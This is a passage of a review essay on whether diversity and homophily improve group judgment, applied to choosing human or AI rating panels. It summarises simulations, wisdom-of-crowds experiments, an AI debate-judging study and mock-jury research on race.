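A simulated group might consist of three pharmacists and three lawyers choosing the best of three draft answers to a medical question. There are 18 arguments, six in favour of each draft. Each argument has a random strength between 0 and 1, and a draft's true quality is the total strength of its arguments. The pharmacists all know the same three arguments for one of the inferior drafts, and the lawyers all know the same three for the other. The simulation deals out the remaining 12 arguments at random,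 two to each person. Everyone starts with five arguments and usually prefers the draft supported by the three their profession shares, while the arguments for the best draft are scattered across the group.

The six take turns to speak. The speaker picks a draft to support and an argument, then passes the argument to one other person. Both picks are partly random but favour whatever seems strongest to the speaker. A draft that seems better by half a point is nearly six times as likely to be picked. The listener adds the argument to the ones they already have and tells everyone if their favourite has changed. The discussion ends when all six prefer the same draft.

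Without homophily, a speaker picks one of five colleagues at random, so 60 per cent of arguments go to the other profession. At a homophily level of 0.9 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, only 7 per cent do. The researchers simulated 5,000 teams at each level. The table gives the share of teams that agreed on the best option, first for hidden profiles and then for an easier task in which one group's common arguments already favour the best option. Its figures for strong homophily come from the upper end of the scale.

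| Starting position | No homophily | Strong homophily |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, but one group has enough arguments to find the best option | 51% | 71% |
| Hidden, and the groups must combine their arguments to find it | 34% | 40% |
| Plain to one group from the start | 95% | 88% |

Homophily helps with hidden profiles by preventing early agreement on the second-best option. When the two groups talk freely, the one that favours the second-best option often wins over the other before anyone has made a good case for the best. Without homophily, 28 per cent of changes of mind were from the worst option to the second-best, compared with 12 per cent at the highest level of homophily. When the groups rarely hear each other, neither gives way, and the discussion continues. Speakers seldom choose the scattered arguments for the best option at first, but over time these arguments emerge and spread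 within one group. Once that group has found the best option, it is hard to dissuade and has time to persuade the other.

Separation doesn't always help. Some teams lost the right answer after one group had found it. This happened more often with strong homophily, because the other group had meanwhile become more attached to a worse option. When the groups must combine their arguments, the gain is only six points, because separation also keeps apart the people who need to hear each other. When one group knows the best option from the start, separation only slows the spread of good arguments.

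A company will seldom know in advance which kind of task it is giving a panel. If the panel faced only tasks like those in the first and last rows of the table, separation would raise its overall accuracy as long as more than about a quarter of the tasks were of the hidden kind. If the hidden tasks were instead like those in the middle row, they would have to make up more than half of the total. This calculation doesn't include discussion time, which increased with homophily, especially above 0.9.

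The benefit persisted across changes in team size, the number of options and arguments, and the balance between the groups. It was largest when the second-best option was nearly as good as the best and the worst was far behind, because a team was then most likely to settle on the second-best. It was smaller with more than two groups, because each group was then less likely to have enough arguments to find the best option by itself.

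All the teams would eventually have found the best option if they had kept exchanging arguments after they agreed. Homophily helped only because it delayed agreement. Other ways of delaying it might work as well and would not require people to avoid those unlike themselves. *Talk Less to Strangers* suggests keeping the groups apart at first and then bringing them together.

### A simulated jury

In *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit in a simulated jury, along with three other effects of diversity. Their simulation creates 100 reasons, each with a strength between 0 and 1 and each pointing at random towards guilt or innocence. The correct verdict is the side with the greater total strength. Twelve jurors start with 15 reasons each. At every step, a random juror states a random reason, and all the others hear and remember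 it. Each juror favours the side with the greater total strength among the reasons they know, and the trial ends when all twelve agree. There are two types of juror, and each result comes from at least 10,000 simulated trials.

In the basic version, one type of juror can start with any of the reasons for guilt and the other with any of the reasons for innocence, and some reasons are open to both. Juries did best with equal numbers of each type. When no reasons were open to both, a jury did no better than chance if either type made up less than a quarter of it. A panel of raters would resemble these juries if some raters mainly noticed an answer's faults and others mainly its strengths.

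The balance of jurors matters less when the evidence is much stronger on one side. When the case for innocence was very strong, juries did about as well as the best juries in the basic version even if only a quarter of the jurors could see the evidence that the others missed. If half could see it, juries were almost always right. Juries needed more of these jurors when the case was closer.

Diversity had large effects when it corrected a bias, but it helped far less when the two types differed only in which reasons they knew, with no tendency towards either side. Mixed juries then brought up fewer duplicate reasons, but their advantage was so small that Grim and colleagues ran 100,000 trials to make it clearly visible. This case is the simulation's closest equivalent to the usual argument that a mixed group knows more.

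In simulations by Grim and colleagues, juries did better when jurors were likely to miss what the other type said. With six jurors of each type and the same access to all the reasons, juries were right 78.6 per cent of the time when everybody heard everything, and 83.5 per cent when jurors had only a 10 per cent chance of hearing a reason from the other type. When the two types noticed evidence on opposite sides and half the reasons were open to both, limiting communication between the types raised the figure from just over 75 to about 82.5 per cent.

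As in the Groningen model, the gain came from talking longer. The twelve jurors together started with about 86 of the 100 reasons, on average, but when everyone heard everything, the average juror knew only 36.4 by the time the jury agreed. Limited communication raised this to 45.1, still less than half of the 100. As communication fell, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line, but the time to a verdict rose exponentially. *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, a later account of the model by Grim, Singer and colleagues, adds that juries would rarely agree if the two types couldn't hear each other.

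In the version that rose from 78.6 to 83.5 per cent, the two types of juror differed only in their label, although Grim and colleagues count the gain as a benefit of diversity. Dividing twelve identical people by coin toss would have had the same effect. A company could get the benefit with a uniform panel by having its members deliberate in two halves before they all meet. Grim and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, among others, for further research.

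In the simulation, unanimous verdicts also do better than simple majorities in every condition, whereas several earlier models found no advantage in unanimity. Grim and colleagues suggest that unanimity lets a jury make full use of its diversity. Part of the advantage may arise simply because requiring unanimity is another way to prolong the discussion. The simulation records a majority verdict as soon as more than half the jurors agree, often before they have heard much evidence.

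### How often does delay help?

Both simulations build on work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who argued in 2007 and 2010 that a scientific community benefits from transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to explore the alternatives and then gives way to consensus. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review article, argues that many methods known to improve group decisions work by maintaining this diversity, including sparse networks, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change course.

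In Zollman's model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works slightly more often. Each round, every doctor gives the drug they think better to 1,000 patients, then updates their belief using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If everyone comes to prefer the old drug, nobody collects any more data on the new one, so the mistake is permanent. When all the doctors see all the results, one unlucky batch can put everyone off the new drug at once. When the doctors form a ring and see only their two neighbours' results, some keep testing the new drug and can later persuade the others to return to it. Doctors in the ring take longer to agree but settle on the better drug more often.

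*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran this model under a wider range of conditions and found the benefit only on hard problems. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1 per cent. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the rate was 51 per cent, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank as the number of doctors grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original rate, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group was right 99.12 per cent of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group.

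Rosenstock and colleagues never found the connected group to be more accurate in this model, so restricting communication mainly wasted time in the conditions they tried. They pointed to related models in which more communication improves accuracy, including one with doctors who often try both drugs regardless of their beliefs and another with biased members who try to sway the rest. They also argued that it is odd to have people ignore good data on hard problems, where data are scarce. Groups could instead require more evidence before they settle a question, or include some members who keep testing the less popular option.

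The objection applies in part to the newer simulations. In the Groningen model, the benefit is also largest on hard tasks, and many of the jury's cases are close because evidence for guilt and innocence is equally strong on average. Grim and colleagues accept that Zollman's effect is limited and warn against concluding that less communication is always better. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* also warns that anything that prolongs disagreement can do harm by delaying agreement on a good theory.

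Estévez-Mujica and colleagues (2018) found the opposite effect of homophily in experiments and simulations. Homophily cut people off from valuable information, and demographically diverse groups in particular solved problems less well. *Talk Less to Strangers* attributes the difference to the task. In the earlier work, people could easily recognise useful information and only had to pass it on, so separation had little benefit. This explanation fits the fall from 95 to 88 per cent in the Groningen model's easy task. But the two projects also differ in other ways, so a fair test would run both kinds of task with the same groups.

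All of these models assume that information is equally useful to everyone, whoever it comes from. Aybas and Jackson (2026), in *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily*, drop this assumption. In their model, people learn from how their friends' choices turn out, and they learn more from a friend who resembles them, since what worked for that friend is more likely to work for them. Homophily therefore improves the quality of the information people receive, but it can also lead them to choose actions that generate less information. Which effect is larger depends partly on how well connected the network is.

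### What the simulations assume

Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible and how it works, but they can't establish how often it operates in real groups. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that researchers don't know well which model fits which real community, so an effect that disappears when the settings change deserves less confidence than one that persists. The finding that delay helps most on hard problems therefore deserves more confidence than any of the percentages. The added time is also hard to convert into real time, because a simulated round or step doesn't correspond to any number of minutes.

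The simulated people are also unusually good at discussion. They report arguments honestly, never forget one, and give a stranger's argument the same weight as a friend's. *Talk Less to Strangers* argues that more realistic biases would make hidden information harder to bring out and so probably increase the value of homophily, but its model doesn't include them. The model also omits the distrust that may grow between groups that rarely speak, which could leave them unable to agree when they meet. Experiments with real discussion groups can test some of these effects.

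For a company choosing raters, the most important assumption is that members of a group know the same things. The Groningen model gives each identity group its own shared arguments, and the basic jury gives each type of juror its own kind of evidence. Because both models assume this sharing, they can't be used to test whether people of the same age, sex or nationality share information or make the same mistakes. Grim and colleagues know of only a few studies suggesting that familiar social groups lean towards evidence on one side of a case. They describe the diversity that helps their juries as a difference in what people notice, which may not match demographic differences.

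## Experiments on estimates and small-group discussion

Experiments can test what the simulations had to assume, including whether people who give similar questionnaire responses make the same mistakes. In the simplest experiments, people estimate something separately, without discussion, and researchers combine the answers of different sets of people. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 subjects. They used the median as the crowd's answer, or the most popular answer if the question had fixed options. On average, the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, a modest gain that a better-chosen crowd might improve on.

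### Separate estimates from mixed and uniform crowds

*Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (de Oliveira and Nisbett, 2018) reports the most direct test of demographic mixing. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), participants completed nine judgment tasks, including predicting the score of a football game between rivals and the votes for presidential candidates. The researchers then averaged the answers of eight people at a time, drawing some crowds from one social group and others from several. Mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate, but typically "by a very small margin".

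De Oliveira and Nisbett identify three conditions that must all hold for a small mixed crowd to beat a uniform one. Social identity must predict people's judgments, its effect must be at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates must fall on opposite sides of the truth (bracketing).

An invented example shows why each condition matters. Nurses and programmers score an answer whose true quality is 60 out of 100, and scores within each profession have a standard deviation of 20 points. In a crowd of eight, individual differences alone give the average score a typical (root-mean-square) error of 20 / √8, or 7.1 points. The mixed crowd has four members from each profession.

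| Nurses' average | Programmers' average | Error, eight nurses | Error, eight programmers | Error, mixed crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 62 | 58 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| 65 | 55 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| 75 | 65 | 16.6 | 8.7 | 12.2 |

Mixing professions doesn't improve accuracy if they judge alike, and barely improves it if their averages differ by four points. A gap of ten points, half a standard deviation, makes the mixed crowd 18 per cent more accurate as long as one profession's average is too high and the other's is too low. In the last row the gap is the same, but both averages are too high. A company that doesn't know which profession is better can then mix them to avoid relying entirely on the worse one, but a company that does know would get more accurate estimates from the better profession alone.

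In seven survey studies, de Oliveira and Nisbett found that real judgment tasks rarely met the three conditions. Yet in de Oliveira Chen and Nisbett's *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, a research poster, between 56 and 84 per cent of participants, depending on the subject, expected a mixed crowd to be the most accurate. No more than 18 per cent correctly expected a tie. Participants also guessed how each social group had answered, and exaggerated the differences. When the researchers averaged these imagined answers as if they were real, mixed crowds still did no better on politics or football, probably because the imagined groups were mostly wrong in the same direction. Mixing helped only on the popularity of a festival concert, where it cut the error by about a quarter.

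In a student thesis with 162 participants, Baars measured error correlation directly. Samples chosen to differ on one demographic trait did not have significantly lower correlations than uniform ones. The study is small, but its result agrees with that of the larger study. Both studies concern numerical estimates by members of the public. Demographic traits may predict other judgments much better, such as whether a remark is insulting, and Nisbett cautions that the weak link he found does not rule out stronger ones elsewhere.

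### Mixing ways of thinking

Researchers can also change how people think without changing their demographics. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, asked 152 people for the dates of 40 historical events. They told one randomly chosen group to reason carefully, with unlimited time, and another to rely on intuition, with seven seconds per question. A third group had unlimited time and no instructions. The table gives the average error in years for crowds of different sizes.

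| Crowd size | All analytical | All intuitive | No instructions | Half analytical, half intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 203 | 186 | 197 |
| 2 | 150 | 159 | 144 | 141 |
| 10 | 101 | 99 | 94 | 77 |
| 48 | 88 | 82 | 79 | 52 |

Neither way of thinking was much better than the other, but they led to different mistakes. The average correlation between two people's errors was 0.18 if both were analytical, 0.07 if both were intuitive, and −0.03 if there was one of each. By the formula for the effective number of raters, ten analytical people count as about 3.8 independent ones, while a group with five of each counts as about 7.4. The mixed crowd's advantage grew with its size, as the mixed panel's did in the earlier calculations.

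Keck and Tang found the same pattern when 98 people forecast the 48 group matches of the 2018 football World Cup, and again when 3,695 people estimated someone's weight from a photograph. In the football study, the forecasts of a mixed crowd of ten were 11.1 percentage points away from the probabilities implied by betting odds, compared with 14.7 for an intuitive crowd and 16.2 for an analytical one.

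This suggests that a company could make its raters' errors less correlated without recruiting anyone new, by asking half of them for a quick first impression. It would have to test this on its own items first, because hurried raters can also make the same mistake. In the ibuprofen example, they would all favour the friendly but dangerous answer.

Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues (2024), in *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser*, studied twins as an extreme case of similarity. In two studies, 602 twins, with average ages of about 12 and 16, estimated the number of sweets in nine jars. The researchers averaged the two estimates in each pair and compared twin pairs with unrelated pairs from the same sample. Pairing each identical twin with an unrelated person instead of their twin reduced the error by 0.11 standard deviations in both studies. For non-identical twins, it made no reliable difference.

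Barneron and colleagues attribute the result to genes, because both kinds of twin share a home but only identical twins share nearly all their genes. The evidence for this is weak. The two studies included only 36 and 33 pairs of identical twins, and the first result barely reached statistical significance. In that study, the difference was 0.06 for same-sex non-identical twins, not far from the 0.11 for identical twins. Even if the result is right, the effect is small, since two people with the same genes, home, age and sex did only about a tenth of a standard deviation worse than strangers. Two crowdworkers who share only an age group and a nationality have much less in common.

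### Seeing other people's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which people could revise their estimates after seeing others' answers. The spread of answers narrowed, but the crowd did not become more accurate. By the identity for averaged scores, a narrower spread with the same crowd error means that individuals became more accurate on average, although Big Think reported that "a whiff of social influence" was enough for the crowd's wisdom to evaporate. The danger is that someone will mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

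Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They recruited people online for an "Intelligence Game" and randomly assigned each to a position in a network or to a control group that saw nobody else's answers. The tasks were simple estimates, such as the number of gumballs in a jar. Exchanging answers reliably made the group's estimate more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts, but the estimate was more likely to get worse when one central person was connected to everybody else.

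In DeGroot's model, a group whose members all have equal influence keeps the same average however long it talks. Becker and colleagues found that the average improved because people with more accurate estimates tended to revise them less. Suppose the truth is 50 and four people answer 50, 60, 70 and 80, for an average of 65. If everyone moves halfway to the average, it stays at 65. If the person at 50 doesn't move and the others do, it falls to 63.1, and further rounds would bring it closer to 50. In a centralised network, the final answer depends mostly on whether the central person is right. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that the control group could also revise their answers, which separates the effect of seeing other people's answers from that of reconsidering their own.

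Network shape can't fully explain the disagreement with Lorenz and colleagues, because their participants had no dominant central member either. In *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and concluded that a network's effect also depends on the spread of people's first answers. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people answer 60, 80, 100, 120 and 640, for an average of 200. Giving any one of the first four extra influence would bring the average closer to the truth. If the last answer were 140 instead, the average would already be 100, and giving anyone extra influence would either leave it unchanged or make it less accurate.

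Some questions also have a wrong answer that appeals to nearly everyone. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that, in laboratory experiments with such questions, people influenced one another substantially even when they could have worked out the answer by logic, and groups easily settled on the tempting wrong answer. People who initially admitted they were unsure learned more than those who were confidently wrong. A company that lets raters see one another's answers might therefore benefit from offering "not sure" as an option.

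Results also depend on what is measured. Social influence usually looks helpful when the measure is how much individuals improve, because people with extreme answers move towards the rest. In the same data, the error of the crowd's average may not change. That error is the more relevant measure for RLHF, since developers train on the combined judgment.

*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) tested whether these gains persist when everyone in a group shares a political outlook. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports that even in such groups, exchanging answers increased factual accuracy and reduced polarization. Becker points out that participants were motivated to be accurate, and the result may not hold for people who want to stir up controversy. Paid raters are probably more like the participants, at least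 when their pay depends on the quality of their work.

### What conversation adds

People who talk can exchange reasons as well as numbers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018; described in WPSU, 2018) ran an experiment with more than 4,000 people at a live event. Each person estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the eight and tried to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 20 individual estimates, or even of 1,400.

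Averaging 1,400 answers removes nearly all the error that comes from individual quirks, so most of what remains is error that people share. The discussions must have reduced some of that shared error, perhaps because groups discarded absurd guesses or worked out an answer from things they knew. Estimates of the four quantities that groups had not discussed did not improve, so the benefit came from discussing the particular question.

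Open conversation tends to resemble a centralised network, because talkative or persuasive people have more influence. The experiment limited their influence by averaging the estimates of four groups that had talked separately, so no single talker could sway more than a quarter of the result. A company with 20 raters for an important item could do the same.

In *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, Navajas, Armand and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure to study how opinions converge. They asked 650 students in Buenos Aires to estimate the prices of eight paintings and discuss four of them in groups of five, for two minutes each. Discussion brought people's private estimates closer together and made them more confident. The groups that started with the widest range of opinions converged the most. One explanation is that people who hear very different estimates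 conclude that the others know something they don't.

The study did not examine accuracy, so this convergence may have been sensible. But a panel recruited for its variety can lose much of that variety within two minutes, while its members become more confident in the result.

### Mixed groups that interact

So far, demographic mixing has had little effect on separate estimates. Two well-known experiments suggest that it matters more when people respond to one another. In *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009), Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale had three members of the same American fraternity or sorority work on a murder mystery. A fourth person then joined them, either from the same house or from another. Groups joined by an outsider named the right suspect 60 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for groups joined by an insider. But the groups with an outsider were less confident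 and thought they had worked together less well. The outsiders had no better information, so the benefit came from how the group reacted to them.

Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014), in *Ethnic Diversity Deflates Price Bubbles*, set up experimental markets in Southeast Asia and North America, where participants traded an asset whose true value they could calculate. Some markets were ethnically uniform and others were mixed, and participants could see who else was taking part before trading began. Prices fitted true values 58 per cent better in the mixed markets. In uniform markets, traders were more willing to accept inflated prices, and their errors were more strongly correlated.

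This is one of the few experiments to connect a demographic trait directly to error correlation. It doesn't contradict de Oliveira and Nisbett, whose participants never saw each other's answers. Traders of the same ethnicity may have adopted one another's mistakes because they trusted prices set by people like themselves, rather than starting with the same mistakes.

In *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways visible differences could make people more careful. People in a mixed group may expect others to hold different views, and so prepare better and pay more attention. In a uniform group, people may assume that those who resemble them are right and feel they ought to agree. Either way, a mixed group could do better even if its members all knew the same things.

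Several experiments support parts of this explanation. In *Hidden figures*, Peters (2021) describes one by Loyd and colleagues in which people prepared less thoroughly for a meeting when they expected the group to be demographically uniform. In another, by Antonio and colleagues, white students discussed a controversial issue in a group and wrote more sophisticated essays afterward when the student holding the minority opinion was black rather than white. Mock-jury research also suggests that people consider the facts more carefully in racially mixed groups.

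But greater scrutiny helps only if the group would otherwise have agreed too readily on something wrong. Doubting the other traders is the right response in a price bubble, but doubting the one nurse on a panel who has noticed a dangerous drug interaction would make the panel worse. Peters cites a study of 97 teams by van Dijk and colleagues in which people expected women to do better on emotional tasks and men on mathematical ones. When these expectations were inaccurate, the wrong people gained influence, and exchanging more information made the teams perform worse.

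The explanation also applies only if people know that their group is mixed. Raters who work alone on a labelling platform know nothing about the rest of their panel, so a company can't expect this benefit from them, even if the pool is varied. Peters proposes that it may be best for people to know that a group is diverse without knowing who belongs to which category. They would then expect disagreement but have no basis for discounting particular colleagues' views. Peters bases this proposal on earlier studies and did not test it, but it would be easy to test with anonymous raters who discuss items in writing.

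If greater scrutiny had large benefits in most groups, studies of ordinary teams should show them. Steel and colleagues review several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Task-related differences (in education, experience or expertise) usually have a small positive association with performance, while demographic differences have a negligible or slightly negative one. One meta-analysis found this contrast only when supervisors or others rated the teams' performance, which could reflect prejudice against mixed teams. When it used objective measures, such as patents or earnings, the contrast disappeared except on highly complex or innovative tasks, where only task-related differences helped.

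These averages may hide benefits and costs that cancel out. Mixed teams can have more trouble communicating and trusting each other, particularly if several differences coincide, as in a group of white male doctors and black female nurses. Outside the laboratory, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019, summarised by Heterodox Academy) found that politically mixed teams of Wikipedia editors wrote better articles. But editors choose what to work on, and good articles may simply attract a wider range of people. The large gains in the murder mystery and the markets, where people did worse if they agreed too easily, are therefore a poor guide to what a typical mixed team will achieve.

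### People and AI models as judges of debates

An experiment from October 2026 is much closer to the work of an AI rating panel. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied AI debate, a proposed method for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. Each made three contributions of up to 100 words, and a judge then decided which statement was true.

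The researchers recruited 507 people and arranged for about half in each condition to start with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Some people judged alone. Others judged alone first, then discussed the debate for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. A third set deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. The table shows how often judgments were correct at each stage.

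| How people judged | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| In a human group | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| With two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| By majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| By vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The last two rows reuse judgments from people who judged alone or in human groups, and count each group's verdict as one result. In every row, except in the last column, most of the improvement came from reading the debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer with no opponent, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

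Voting added little. Before the debate, these people were right slightly less than half the time, and majorities did no better, as Condorcet's theorem would predict. After it, individuals were right about 61 per cent of the time and majorities 62.5 per cent. Weighting votes by confidence did somewhat better, which makes sense because people who were at least 75 per cent confident after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time. But the percentages suggest there were only about 72 groups, so a difference of three or four points between voting methods could be chance.

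Discussion didn't help the human groups, although it did help the groups of five at the live event. One likely reason is that everyone in a group had just read the same debate, so they had little new information to exchange. Carro and colleagues balanced people's initial beliefs but did not compare groups of similar people with more varied groups, so we can't learn how similarity affects group judgment from the human part of the experiment.

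The researchers varied similarity among AI judges. They formed panels of three or seven models and instructed some members to start from a true belief and the rest from a false one. The majority was always larger by one member, and it held the true belief in some panels and the false belief in others. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels used five models from three companies, and each judge also received a demographic persona. The researchers then compared accuracy before and after deliberation.

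With seven judges, deliberation raised the accuracy of diverse panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Uniform panels went from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a fall that could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of panel was clear. With three judges, the difference was in the same direction but less certain. Forcing uniform panels of three to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Enlarging a panel from three to seven judges made no significant difference under any method.

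During deliberation in panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5 per cent of the time) than they corrected a wrong one (8.6 per cent). The reverse was true in diverse panels of seven, where they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time.

The diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both model and persona, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The difference in models seems the more likely cause, but different models can still make similar mistakes. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, measured an average correlation of 0.855 between the errors of AI models. The diverse panels were also nine to eleven points more accurate before they read the debate, which suggests that some of their members ignored the false belief they had been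 given. These panels may have deliberated better because more of their members knew the answer. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, so it remains unclear whether a diverse panel of AI judges needs to deliberate.

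## Mock juries and real trials

Members of a trial jury usually have to talk until they agree on one verdict about events that none of them saw. Researchers study juries through mock-jury experiments and the court records of real trials. In the experiments, volunteers watch or read about a case and then deliberate, and the experimenter can decide who sits with whom. In real trials, the stakes are real, but lawyers have influenced who sits on the jury. Most of this research is American, and most of it concerns race.

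### Mixed and all-White juries at the same trial

For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Sommers formed 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. About 60 per cent of the participants were doing jury service at a county courthouse, and the rest had answered newspaper advertisements. Fourteen juries were all White, and 15 had four White and two Black members. Everyone watched a 30-minute video summary of the trial of a Black man for sexual assault. The two victims were White, and neither could identify the attacker's face. Hair and semen from the scene were consistent with the defendant's but not definite matches.

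Sommers seated two Black jurors rather than one because earlier research had found that a lone member of a minority, who has no ally, is especially likely to stay quiet or give in to the majority. He wanted to test other racial mixes, but the court limited how many Black people he could take from its jury pool.

Jurors could see one another from the start, and they recorded a private verdict before any discussion.

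| Jurors | Voted guilty before discussion |
|---|---|
| All-White juries | 50.5% |
| Mixed juries, all members | 30.7% |
| Mixed juries, White members | 33.8% |
| Mixed juries, Black members | 23.3% |

At these rates, an all-White jury starts with an average of 3.0 guilty votes out of six, and a mixed jury with 1.8. If the White members of mixed juries had voted like those of all-White juries, a mixed jury would have started with 2.5. More than half of the difference therefore came from White jurors, who judged the same evidence differently depending on the jury's racial makeup.

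The juries then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. Coders watched the recordings and counted how many of 46 case facts each jury raised and how many false statements its members made about the case.

| Average per jury | Mixed | All-White |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of deliberation | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts raised | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |

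Mixed juries talked for longer and covered more, yet they made fewer mistakes. Both kinds of jury corrected about two-thirds of their errors, so Sommers's figures don't support his claim that mixed juries were more likely to correct a mistake. Mixed juries left fewer errors uncorrected because they made fewer.

White jurors supplied most of the extra facts in mixed juries. They introduced an average of 5.3 facts each, compared with 4.7 for Black jurors and 4.3 for members of all-White juries. White jurors also made fewer errors in mixed juries (0.7 each) than in all-White ones (1.2). Black jurors contributed more on the subject of race, such as its bearing on eyewitness accuracy or police investigations. Racism came up in five all-White juries, and in all five somebody objected that it was irrelevant. Somebody raised that objection in only two of the nine mixed juries where racism came up.

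Sommers suggests that White jurors in mixed groups paid closer attention because they wanted to avoid prejudice or expected to have to justify themselves. This is a version of the scrutiny explanation for mixed groups, but he did not measure anyone's motives. He also warns that people trying hard to be fair can overcorrect. The coders could see the racial make-up of each jury as they counted its errors, although they did not know what he expected to find. Since the defendant was Black, the experiment can't show whether a mixed jury would be equally careful in a case unrelated to race.

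Only one of the 29 juries convicted. The rest acquitted the defendant or failed to agree within the hour, so Sommers could not compare verdicts. His experiment is good evidence that mixed juries can have better discussions, but it doesn't show whether they reach better decisions.

### Strong and weak cases

Researchers can test a jury's judgment without knowing whether the defendant is guilty by varying the strength of the evidence. A good jury should convict more often when the case is stronger. Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera used this test in a 2022 paper, which Bergold describes in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. In their first study, 433 Black and White members of the public watched either a stronger or a weaker case and deliberated in juries of four to seven.

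The researchers rated the reasoning in each statement jurors made. Pointing out a discrepancy in the defence's account counted as advanced reasoning, but repeating that a man had not gone outside straight away didn't. Mixed juries reasoned at a higher level, but they were no better at telling the strong case from the weak one. All the juries' verdicts fitted the strength of the evidence, so better reasoning may have had little room to improve them. A harder pair of cases would test this.

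In the second study, 329 students first played a game with Monopoly money that made some of them feel richer and more powerful than others. Juries that mixed the two groups also deliberated more thoroughly than juries drawn from only one. Differences other than race can therefore have this effect, and even a difference created minutes earlier may be enough.

Bergold (2017), in an earlier account of the research titled *Diversity's Impact on the Quality of Deliberations*, adds that both minority and majority jurors made more and better contributions in racially mixed juries. In the Monopoly study, mixed juries were more likely to acquit than juries whose members all had little money. But without knowing whether the defendant was guilty, nobody can say which juries made fewer mistakes.

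### Changed minds, unchanged verdicts

The best evidence on whether a minority's views reach the verdict comes from a much larger experiment. *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) analyses 2,694 people whom an earlier research team had randomly assigned to 449 six-person mock juries. A survey firm had recruited the participants in Phoenix, Arizona. Each jury considered one of 15 invented lawsuits in which a company's conduct led to an injury.

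In one case, a parked train kept the gates at a railway crossing lowered for more than an hour. Hundreds of drivers went around them, and the police warned the railway company. One woman waited 15 minutes, drove around the gates and was hit by a second train. Jurors decided how severely to punish the company, both on a scale from 0 to 8 and in dollars. This question has no correct answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than accuracy.

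Jurors of colour generally favoured harsher punishments. The Journal of Politics paper *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* reports that, after the first round of discussion, the more people of colour there were on a jury, the harsher the punishment its members privately preferred, whether they were White or not. But the verdicts of these juries were no harsher than those of all-White juries.

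Opinions can shift without changing a unanimous verdict because the verdict depends on who gives way. Jurors whose preferences were far from the rest of the group's had trouble moving the verdict towards their own position. This disadvantage was about 50 per cent larger for jurors of colour than for White jurors who disagreed with their group to a similar extent. Being outnumbered therefore doesn't fully explain why the views of jurors of colour had so little effect on verdicts.

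*Minds, Not Votes*, a reanalysis by the AI system comradeS (2026), reproduced all 158 figures in the original paper's three main tables. It also found that the original calculation had wrongly treated jurors as statistically independent, although members of the same jury had just talked to one another. After this was corrected, the effect on private opinions was still clear for juries with five White members, but not for those with four. The main contrast, between changed opinions and unchanged verdicts, held up in 14 further tests.

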